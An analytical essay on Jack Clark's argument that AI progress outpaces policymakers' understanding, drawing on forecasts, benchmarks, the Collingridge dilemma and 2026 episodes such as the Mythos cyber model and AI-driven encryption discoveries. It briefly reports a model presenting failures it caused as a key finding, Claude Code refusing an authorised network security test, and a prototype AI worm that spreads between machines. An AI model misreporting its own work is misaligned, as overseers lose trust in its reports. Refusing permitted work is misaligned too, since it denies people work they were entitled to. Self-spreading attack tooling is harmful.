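# Jack Clark on the gap between AI progress and what policymakers understand

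## What Clark claims and where the claim comes from

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, and the author of Import AI, a weekly newsletter on AI research. He has argued for years that AI improves faster than governments and the public realise, and that the lag leads to bad policy. He has made the case in newsletters, papers and lectures, with different emphases, and it comes down to four steps:

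1. AI capabilities rise quickly. A capability is something an AI system can do when a person uses it well, whether or not anyone yet uses it that way.
2. Understanding outside the AI laboratories rises slowly. This opens a perception gap, a difference between what AI systems can do and what policymakers and the public believe they can do.
3. Governments therefore react to surprises. They make policy in haste after a development has caught them out, when they could have prepared for it.
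4. Governments should repair this by measuring AI, building their own capacity to evaluate it, and making developers disclose more.

Clark makes factual claims about AI capability and policymakers' understanding of it, and a causal claim that poor understanding leads to hasty policy. He also recommends a fix, which could be wrong even if his other claims are right.

Each step can fail on its own. Officials might follow AI closely and still act late because their legislature is deadlocked. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) draws a similar distinction for robots that run on general AI models, separating the time before a government can see the robots' effects, the time it takes to respond to a verified signal, and the time before help reaches workers who lose out. Liu notes that institutions can stay badly matched to the problem even when they have adequate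 data. If that holds for AI in general, a government could close the perception gap and still respond slowly.

### From a newsletter to the AI Index

By his own account, Clark worked as a reporter, covering distributed systems for the technology site The Register and neural networks for Bloomberg, before becoming policy director at OpenAI and later co-founding Anthropic. In March 2026 Anthropic made him its Head of Public Benefit, in charge of the Anthropic Institute, an internal group that stress-tests the company's models and studies their effects on work and society. Clark argues, much as a reporter would, that people decide badly because nobody has told them clearly what is happening.

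Clark's newsletter, Import AI, began on 1 August 2016. In *Issue 1*, Clark (2016) gave readers a puzzle from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. He told them that they had probably got it right and that a computer would probably get it wrong. The newsletter now has more than 100,000 readers a week, according to *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a biography on the website of the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

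In describing the newsletter's purpose, Clark says the greatest challenge of the century is to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to a large number of people. He wants to reduce information asymmetries, situations in which one party knows much more than another. In AI, the better-informed party is usually the developer. Companies produced over 90 percent of notable frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). These companies increasingly withhold their training code and the size of their datasets. Clark believes that if people can solve such asymmetries, "we will naturally build the infrastructures necessary to maintain stability". But publishing facts is not enough on its own to make this happen "naturally", since plenty of well-documented problems have never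 produced the institutions to deal with them.

Clark's early attempt to measure AI progress was a spreadsheet of AI systems' scores on Atari games, machine translation, and ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs for testing image recognition. Each of these is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems. Evaluation is the broader word for any structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves. Clark recalls in *Import AI 458* that academics at Stanford were planning to graph the same kind of data, and that he became a co-founder of their project, the AI Index, an annual report on the state of the field.

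Stanford University's *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017) credits the idea for the index to the computer scientist Yoav Shoham and lists Clark, then at OpenAI, on the steering committee that Shoham assembled. Shoham complained that "we are flying blind in our discussions" of AI. The team wanted something like gross domestic product or a stock index for the field, and it tracked at least 18 measures, from published papers and course enrolments to job openings and scores on speech recognition. Most of these measure activity around AI and some measure what AI can do, but a minister could not learn from any of them how to respond.

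Clark still sits on the committee. The 2026 edition has a theme close to his, which Stanford HAI describes as the gap "between what AI can do and how prepared we are to manage it". But preparedness is broader than perception, since a government can know exactly what AI does and still have no plan for it. Because Clark helps steer the index, it is also weaker support for his claim than a fully independent source would be.

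In *Information Markets and AI Development*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, Clark (2023) gave the thesis in its shortest form: "Good governance depends on good information." He also wrote that most governments were losing the capacity for a well-calibrated view of AI just as its large-scale deployment was beginning. This is a stronger claim than saying that governments learn slowly, and evidence for one doesn't establish the other.

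### The Oxford lecture

Clark's fullest recent statement is a lecture he gave at the University of Oxford on 20 May 2026 and printed in the newsletter. He starts with a graph of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which tracks successive AI models across more than 40 benchmarks. He says most people see only a bunch of lines going up, so he describes the progress through specific events. AI passed the bar exam in March 2023. It reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and gold a year later. In 2025 it was co-authoring new proofs. Later, Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, found previously unknown flaws in software.

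Clark expects this to continue, because performance has grown fairly predictably with computing power and data, and companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing facilities. Some future progress is therefore "already locked in". He predicts that by December 2028 AI systems will be able to design their own successors without human help.

This is the best-supported part of the argument, and Clark himself has mostly erred by underestimating. Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, an interview recorded in March 2025, introduces him as someone who had repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In it, he forecasts economic growth from AI of 3 to 5 percent, far below the 20 to 30 percent some enthusiasts predicted, because he thought the physical world would resist change. Fourteen months later he told his Oxford audience to expect a boom in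 economic activity "the likes of which we have never seen". When someone at the centre of the field changes his view that much in that time, it is hardly surprising that others are slow to understand. But the change also shows that AI's capability and its economic effect are separate questions, so an official who doubts the boom may still understand what the models can do.

The lecture's title, *Explore the future, or retreat from the present*, refers to a choice. People can explore the future by accepting that AI will keep improving and asking what they want to do with it, or retreat from the present by ignoring or dismissing what the technology implies. Clark argues that retreating forces individuals and societies into "reactivity or passivity", because AI will keep advancing anyway and they will have fewer choices by the time they pay attention to it again.

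Clark uses Anthropic as his example of exploration. He went on paternity leave in November 2025 and returned in late February 2026. While he was away, the company released a model called Claude Opus 4.6. He had tried it in spare moments and knew it was good, but he had not grasped how much it had changed the company. Some colleagues had stopped writing code and spent their time assigning work to the model and checking the results.

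This anecdote is the lecture's best evidence for a perception gap. Clark, a co-founder with access to the model, misjudged its effects after about three months away. The anecdote is also a problem for a remedy based on test scores, because he had used the model himself and still missed the important change in how people had reorganised their work around it.

Clark then says that "much of the rest of the world seems to be in denial" about today's systems, let alone those of the next six months or year. His evidence is the contrast with Anthropic, which sells the technology and gains when people take it seriously. He cites no survey of officials and no example of a government misjudging a capability. He had not always thought governments so slow. In the 2025 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen predicted that parts of the US government would be among the last places to feel the effects of strong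 AI. Clark disagreed, suggesting that large, established companies might resist more.

"Denial" also doesn't quite fit Clark's earlier description of the problem as an information asymmetry, which means that some people lack facts that others have. People in denial have the facts, or could easily get them, and refuse the conclusion. Publishing more data helps with an information asymmetry. The lecture's answer to denial is that people have to accept the premise that AI will keep getting better and then decide what to do about it.

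Clark compares AI with the pandemic to show the harm of retreat. He says societies became reactive by "acting too late in the face of the COVID exponential". If infections double every three days, 100 cases become about 100,000 in a month, and for most of that month the number looks manageable. A government that waits for full hospitals has already lost its easiest options. The comparison supports acting early on a steep trend, but it fits the rest of Clark's case less well. An infection is a unit of harm that officials can count, whereas a point on a capabilities index is not. Many governments that acted late in early 2020 also had access to published case counts, so a lack of measurement can't have been their whole problem.

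Slowing AI would also narrow the gap, and Clark doesn't dismiss the idea. He tells the Oxford audience that it would likely be a good thing if it could be done "elegantly", but rival companies and countries are racing one another and no coordinated global slowdown exists. In September 2026 he told Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*, that no single company can solve this problem by stopping alone. His argument therefore emphasizes understanding, because governments have to get faster if nobody can slow the capabilities.

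### The dilemma behind it

The worry is older than modern AI. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described the "dilemma of control", which Genus and Stirling quote and examine in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, society can still change it but doesn't know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, people and industries depend on the technology, and control has become "costly and slow". For example, countries began to clean up car emissions only after millions of polluting cars were on the road.

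Writers on technology law have a related idea, the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines it as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Some activities end up under obsolete rules and others under none.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) does not treat the lag as a fault. It argues that the larger danger lies in the response to new technology, because lawmakers who rush may lose the durability and generality that make law worth having. Clark also warns against hurried lawmaking, so his view is closer to the paper's than it first appears. They differ on whether governments should use the time before a surprise to prepare something new or rely on the general law they already have.

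*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, is the most useful treatment of Collingridge for judging Clark's claim. It separates the dilemma into knowledge of what the risks are and what causes them, and control, which means having the legal authority, administrative competence and political support to intervene. Over the past forty years, the tension between the two has been real but less crippling than Collingridge's starkest wording suggests. Regulators have done well where a new technology causes harm by a familiar route, as when a new engine emits a known pollutant, and where operators build caution into the system, as in civil aviation. They have done worse with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and diffuse, loosely defined capabilities. General-purpose AI seems to fall into all three of these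 difficult groups.

Clark's remedy is mostly to improve what policymakers know. Collingridge, according to Genus and Stirling, put little faith in better forecasts and wanted decisions that society could reverse cheaply. He advised keeping several technical options open, avoiding large sunk costs, and preferring technologies whose failures show up quickly and cost little to correct. A government could follow that advice without knowing much about what the next AI model will do.

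Clark adds to the old dilemma the claim that part of the ignorance is avoidable. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) write in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that AI's policy challenges are "not inherently illegible", because the field routinely produces data that governments could use. Researchers publish papers and benchmark results openly, and Clark observes that they already use these results to guide their own work, as an informal kind of self-regulation. A government that gathered the same data would see some developments years before they reached the market, which is an advantage over the regulators Collingridge had in mind.

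However, it covers only part of what they lacked, because Collingridge was writing about social consequences and a benchmark measures capability. An official can learn from a high score on a hacking test that a model can break into software, but not who will use it or how much damage they will do. Some of the most valuable information is also not public. When Anthropic announced the institute that Clark leads, it said the institute would have access to "information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess", and promised to report candidly on what it learned. Governments can get that information only if the companies share it, by choice or because a law requires it.

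## Why governments and the public fall behind

During his paternity leave in late 2025, Clark spent less time on AI than usual, which gave him the distance to think about why most people can't see what is happening in the field. He wrote a short essay about this, "Silent Sirens, Flashing For Us All", and published it in *Import AI 438*.

While his family slept, Clark opened Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and asked for a simulation of predators and prey in a computer-generated world. The model behind the tool, Claude Opus 4.5, produced one in about five minutes at the first attempt. Something similar had taken Clark several weeks a decade earlier, but he was still teaching himself to program then, and he guessed that an experienced hobbyist would need several hours. He then added a day and night cycle and a database of past runs. Most of the additions worked first time, though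 he found some of the code "pretty ghastly". When the baby woke up, nobody else had seen any of what he had made.

People fall behind partly because what they correctly learn about AI can be out of date within a year. In August 2025 Anthropic tested whether its models could help people control a four-legged robot. Claude Opus 4.1 could do none of the tasks alone, and people working with it took 181 minutes to finish the set. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 finished all but one of the tasks in under ten minutes with no human help, as Clark reported in *Import AI 466*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that in six months the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy video game, to winning over 90 percent of runs at its base difficulty.

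Laboratories also use the newest systems before anyone else. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science with an internal version of Astra, a model it had not yet released. Official documents don't always help outsiders catch up. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller one, saving its researchers several weeks. An official who read all 81 pages of the company's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks, would not have learned this.

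Most of this activity is barely visible in daily life. Clark walked around his town and saw no drones or self-driving cars. His social media feeds held a few synthetic images among the usual photographs, news and jokes. People who see so little of it have to rely on what others tell them. Morris (2026) argues in *VET* that public talk about AI has become polarised and exaggerated enough to threaten the public's understanding of it.

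In principle, anyone could see for themselves what AI can do, as Clark did. But he says this takes curiosity, affordable access to a strong model, the ability to turn curiosity into a task, and time to experiment. Most people don't have all four, so they ask a chatbot how to roast a turkey and never see what else it can do.

Access is uneven even for governments. An official who can use only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, doesn't see the latest capabilities. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier. Access can also end suddenly. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled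 them for every customer within hours.

Skill in using AI may matter more than access to it, because an official who tests only ready-made tools, even in good faith, can underestimate what AI can do. Clark's newsletter describes an experiment in which researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI had AI systems and ten security professionals look for weaknesses in a real university network of about 8,000 machines. Claude Code refused the task, and another ready-made tool stalled early and found nothing. The researchers then tried ARTEMIS, their own software, in which one AI supervises many specialised helpers. With it, AI performed at the level of the professionals, and some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a human tester.

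A brief trial can also make a model seem more capable than it is. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, had access to Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. But he finds it well behind people in important parts of many tasks, and says these gaps have become harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. A visitor who sees an impressive demonstration may miss them.

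Clark expected the problem to worsen. By the summer of 2026, he wrote, many people who worked with frontier systems would feel they lived in a "parallel world" to people who didn't, and an "AI economy" would move much faster than everything else. The economic prediction has held up well. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, but the writer Benjamin Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment that October (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). The same pattern would also appear if AI were simply slow to spread. The prediction about how people would feel is harder to check, although Clark's own surprise when he returned to Anthropic in February fits it.

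### How wrong an old picture can be

When progress is fast, a modest delay in an official's information can produce a large error. As an illustration, suppose a measure of capability doubles every *d* months and the official's information is *L* months old. The true level is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times the level the official has in mind. If *d* is 4 and *L* is 12, the measure has doubled three times, so the official's figure is too low by a factor of 8.

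Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, give a real doubling time to use in the formula. The index tests AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects on which judges rate the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent at the launch. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, which is about 16 times higher, or one doubling roughly every three months. An official who last checked the index at its launch would have a figure about 16 times too low.

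The formula assumes that growth is steady and that the official's understanding was accurate when it formed. It also assumes that a doubling means the same thing at every level, which it doesn't on this index. Going from 2.5 to 5 percent changes almost nothing for a client who hires freelancers, while going from 41 to 82 percent would change a great deal. The score also can't double twice more, because it would pass 100 percent, and two points aren't enough to establish a trend. The factor of 8 isn't a measurement, but the calculation is a good reason to ask how old an official's information is.

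### The evidence for a gap

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concluded that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. The table shows some of his comparisons, including his own forecasts, which were higher than most.

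| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
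| Share of work tasks that people do with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

These large errors are about the future, and a person can know exactly what today's models do and still guess wrongly about next year's. The programming benchmark comes closest to showing a false belief about the present. Todd made his panel forecasts after joining in August 2025, and AI passed his figure for the end of 2026 within about four months. The average expert, superforecaster and member of the public had all guessed even lower. People whose forecasts were that wrong after four months probably already had an outdated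 view of what AI could do.

The experts' mistakes show that people need to know how to read the data as well as where to find it. This complicates Clark's description of the problem as one of missing information, because these researchers worked in the field and could see the published scores. Todd says his own early forecasts were too low because he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also didn't see that, on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20. His forecasts improved once he had corrected both mistakes.

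Some people instead overestimated AI progress, as would an official who had taken *AI 2027* literally. This widely read scenario from 2025 described AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65 percent of the pace they had predicted. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent.

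There is little direct evidence on policymakers. Todd scored the public and three kinds of specialist, but not legislators or civil servants. They might do worse than the specialists because they have less time for the subject, or better than the public because people brief them. The US order about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggests that the government was not ignorant about AI, since it would have had little reason to keep foreigners from using the models if it thought they were unimportant. There is good evidence that most people underestimated how fast AI would improve, but much weaker evidence that policymakers misjudge what AI can do now, which is the claim Clark's argument depends on.

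### Could the officials be right?

Even if officials underrate the models, they may be right about what the models are changing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capability improves. Narayanan and Kapoor first made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

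The argument is about diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. A health official who says that AI has not yet changed the supply of new medicines could be correct, and could understand the reason better than someone at an AI laboratory. Kapoor and colleagues think the official should also ask how to make trials faster.

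AI helped with 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, and Todd expects 12 percent by 2027, roughly one doubling in one to two years. If he is right, the lag formula implies that an official whose information is a year old underestimates the use of AI by a factor of two at most. The same official could be wrong about capability by a factor of 8 or 16. It therefore matters whether someone who says that governments are behind is talking about use or capability.

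Epoch AI's tests on its own work help explain why the use of AI lags behind its capabilities. The group gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the leading models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

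The models did better in the next round, in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent, and two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Still, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Epoch's results therefore agree with the impression of an official who sees few jobs fully automated.

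But Epoch's results suggest that this could change abruptly. Work that is 82 percent acceptable still needs a person to find and fix the rest. Once a model reliably meets the whole standard, an employer can hand the task over. Epoch has already dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try, and the group now partly automates that step in its daily work. If other tasks go the same way, officials who wait for visible effects will see few of them for a long time before many appear at once.

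Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. The Remote Labor Index is hard to reconcile with this, because its paid freelance projects have no answer key, yet the best score on them rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent. But each project comes with a brief that somebody else has written, and agents still fail more than half of the projects.

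Research has no such brief, and the gap looks wider there. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors graded the results as they would a submission to a leading AI conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction. A second system, using GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the papers.

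Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew AI had written what they were reading. Newer models have overtaken both models in the study. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan all worked on the study, so it isn't independent support for their view. Clark accepted the result anyway. In *Import AI 467*, he called it "somewhat bearish" for the idea that AI will soon improve itself, and wrote that "the singularity could be delayed". In the same issue, he reported OpenAI's ten mathematical solutions, which he thought might be a sign of the creativity the agents had lacked.

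Clark once held a version of the slow-diffusion view and based his modest growth forecast of 2025 on it. By early 2026 he was warning that people who assume AI will be like any other technology will "get hit by a tidal wave" (Clark, in *Import AI 447*). That warning is his closest response to Kapoor and Narayanan, whom he doesn't name. It is a weak one, because in the economics paper he was discussing, the limit on growth is people's capacity to check what AI agents have done, a human bottleneck much like the ones Kapoor and colleagues describe.

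Some of AI's effects don't have to wait for organisations to change. Officials who see little change have a good case on growth and medicine, because companies must rearrange their work before AI raises output, and patients must wait for trials. But a computer attack needs only a few capable people. In Import AI 467, Clark describes a prototype worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, which researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere built around an open-weight model from 2025. The worm uses the computers it has taken over to work out how to attack the next ones, and a full attack succeeded about 37 percent of the time. Officials can't judge that risk by how many businesses have adopted AI.

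## Whether the gap is what makes policy reactive

Whittlestone and Clark argued in 2021 that officials' misjudgement of AI is a cause of bad policy. Governments lack detailed, timely information about AI. When a company then deploys a system that officials did not expect, the unpleasant surprise leads to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". They wrote that the lack of information has "caused or exacerbated" many of the policy challenges, which leaves room for other causes.

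Two of their examples are facial recognition, which private companies such as Clearview AI had spread widely, and deepfakes, videos fabricated or altered with AI. They thought governments could have anticipated both, because researchers had worked on the techniques for well over a decade. An official who followed image-recognition benchmarks would have noticed that commercial use was near, and could have ordered checks for bias before anyone deployed the systems. They considered governments' usual practice of calling in experts for each new problem too slow.

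Facial recognition is an awkward example, because the US government was already measuring it. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred systems and published 1,200 pages of technical analysis on how they performed for different groups of people. Whittlestone and Clark cite this work with approval. But the agency measured accuracy, and its results didn't warn officials about Clearview's business. Much of the alarm about Clearview was over its copying billions of photographs from the web without asking anyone, which most people learned about from the New York Times in January 2020.

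### How the predictions turned out

Whittlestone and Clark predicted what would happen if governments did not adopt their proposal for monitoring AI. Governments have since partly adopted it, so later events are not a clean test of the predictions.

One prediction was that companies would deploy harmful AI and that governments would lack the tools to deal with it. Clearview fits that prediction. From 2022 the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined it 20 million euros, and the Dutch authority fined it 30.5 million in 2024. They used a European privacy law that had applied since 2018, so governments didn't need to rush through a new one. Clearview, which has no office in the European Union, denied that the law covered it. The regulators knew what the company was doing but couldn't make it stop.

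Deepfakes also caused harm for years before Congress acted, even though it had been told about them. Clark, then at OpenAI, testified at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on deepfakes in June 2019. In 2025, six years later, Congress passed a federal law against publishing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, so its response was slow rather than hurried.

The European Union's AI Act is the best example supporting the prediction of hurried lawmaking. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and negotiators worked out most of the rules for such models during 2023, finishing in a marathon session that December. Meanwhile, Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks. In this case, a deployment surprised governments and they rushed to respond. But some negotiators had raised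 the issue of general-purpose systems before ChatGPT existed, and the new rules took effect in stages, which left time to work out the details.

The prediction about harm has therefore held up better than the one about haste. Delay has been the more common failure in Washington, and Congress still has not passed a law on frontier models. Ignorance could explain some of the delay, but so could the downsides of acting.

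### What it costs an official to act

Clark described that drawback himself in April 2025, in an essay in *Import AI 410* called "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult". "Eschatological" means concerned with the end of the world, and the essay is about people who go into AI policy because they believe badly managed AI could end the world. Clark tells them that they often don't realise how crazy they sound, and asks them to imagine the day of the official they are trying to persuade.

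The official makes coffee while thinking about a land war in Europe, then worries over breakfast about trade and rising prices. The United States and China seem headed for conflict. A classified briefing describes seventeen groups planning attacks on the public. Then an earnest young person with a PhD arrives to say that "something akin to god" is coming in two years and that everyone will die unless the official makes it the priority.

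Just learning whether this is true would take a lot of time. The official's staff are already overloaded, and to make room they might have to drop another subject, such as constituents' medical problems. The experts also disagree. Some call AI mostly hype, some call it important and want the government to leave it alone, and some think it will probably kill everyone. Better measurement could help settle whether AI is mostly hype, since a test can show whether a model does what its makers claim, but it would do much less to settle whether the government should regulate AI.

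An official who gets through all this has four kinds of action to choose from:

- **Taking things away**, for example by banning exports of advanced chips to certain countries. This costs a very large industry money and adds to international tension.
- **Building expertise in government**, for example by creating an AI safety institute. Either other work loses scarce staff, or the official has to win new money that other deserving groups also want.
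- **Negotiating voluntary commitments with companies.** They will assign far more people to the talks and hold the best information. If the official succeeds, critics will allege capture by corporate interests.
- **Changing the law.** This requires a large coalition and a great deal of political capital. Companies will fight the law or try to bend it to their advantage, and opponents will pick over its effects for years.

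An official who does all four gets little reward. They may have delayed a catastrophe that most people had never heard of, and they may never find out whether the measures worked.

Clark says he isn't excusing policymakers, but his essay weakens the simple version of his argument, that policy is reactive because policymakers don't understand AI. By the end, the official understands the issue, and every option still has significant drawbacks. A well-informed official might reasonably wait until an accident or scandal makes voters care, then act quickly while the support lasts. From outside, this would look like the reactive policy that Whittlestone and Clark described, but the accident or scandal would have changed what the official could get through the legislature, not what the official knew.

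Ignorance still matters in this account because it makes the other steps harder. An official who can't judge a company's claims will negotiate worse commitments and write a weaker law. But ignorance is one of several causes of reactive policy, and removing it would leave the others in place.

### Two warnings in 2026

Two events in 2026 make it possible to compare what officials knew with what they did. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Because of this ability, the company withheld it from general release and gave it to selected organisations to help them repair their software. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the disclosure jolted the Trump administration into an unprecedented role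 as the industry's gatekeeper.

That sequence seems to fit Clark's mechanism, in which a surprise leads to a sudden change of policy, but it can't show whether officials were responding to new information or to public pressure. Axios doesn't say when they first heard about the model. If Anthropic had briefed them weeks before the public announcement, they may have been responding to the pressure it created.

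In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that Mythos was a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. An official who had followed the trend would have expected this level of skill at exploiting flaws, but not until about November 2026. Whittlestone and Clark had listed AI that attacks software on its own among the things governments should watch. A government that had followed their advice would have had good reason to prepare, though it could not have tested a model that Anthropic had not yet released.

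The later order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which caused every customer to lose access, looks imprecise and perhaps hurried, but underestimating AI is a poor explanation for it.

In the second case, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told two US agencies that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models for the government. These conversations had been going on since the summer. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, but it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence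 officials feared that China would steal the work.

VandeHei doesn't name the sources for this account, but Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed part of it. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, they say they "promptly" reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't check how promptly they reported them.

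The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA and two other agencies said the same day that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also called them a "significant threat", according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). These statements can all be true, but they are hard to take in together.

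The confusion was worse because Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on some of the new post-quantum standards two days before. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had to explain that this was a separate matter. Its chief technology officer said the agency had learned of the other discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, call the week's warnings a "chaotic rollout" that left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was. Bitcoin plunged, and by Saturday a US official was assuring people that they didn't need to hoard food.

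So the announcement was not orderly, despite months of private notice. The agencies had to alarm network operators enough to make them act, without causing a panic or telling adversaries where to look. They would have faced that conflict even if they had understood AI better.

The notice does seem to have helped in other ways. VandeHei reports that it prompted the NSA to warn the public sooner than even the companies had expected. The agency also published instructions on which older methods to remove, and suggested stopgaps for systems that operators can't yet upgrade. It could do this because the government had already been preparing for the threat from quantum computers. Federal standards for post-quantum encryption had existed since 2024, and Matishak and Martin note that President Trump had signed an order in June 2026 that set deadlines for the switch from 2030 to 2035. When AI turned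 out to be a threat as well, the agencies could speed up an existing programme.

The two cases differed in too many other ways to attribute any difference between them to early notice. An agency with deep expertise is responsible for encryption, and a replacement was ready. The flaws that Mythos Preview could exploit were scattered through software that thousands of organisations maintain. By the summer, officials also had the experience of April.

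The cryptography case also shows that some policymakers know more than others. The NSA knew for months what the public, and presumably most legislators, did not. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several AI models without announcing it, and compares this to a secret regulatory regime. Someone who judged the government only by its public actions would underestimate both what it knew and what it was doing.

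### Why rivals who understand the risk may still race

During 2026 Clark began to put more weight on the difficulty of coordinating a slowdown, an obstacle that has little to do with ignorance. In June he and Marina Favaro, who leads the Anthropic Institute, called for a coordinated way for AI developers and governments to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, as Quartz (2026) reported. They were concerned that AI systems might soon design their own successors. In September he told Inskeep and Al-Waheidi that slowing AI is a "collective action problem", a situation in which everyone would gain if all acted but each has reason not to act alone.

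Many of his competitors' employees agreed. On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Clark was one of 1,324 people who had signed it by early August, according to the blogger Willison (2026). Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary, but were not demanding an immediate one. The statement, which the newsletter thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

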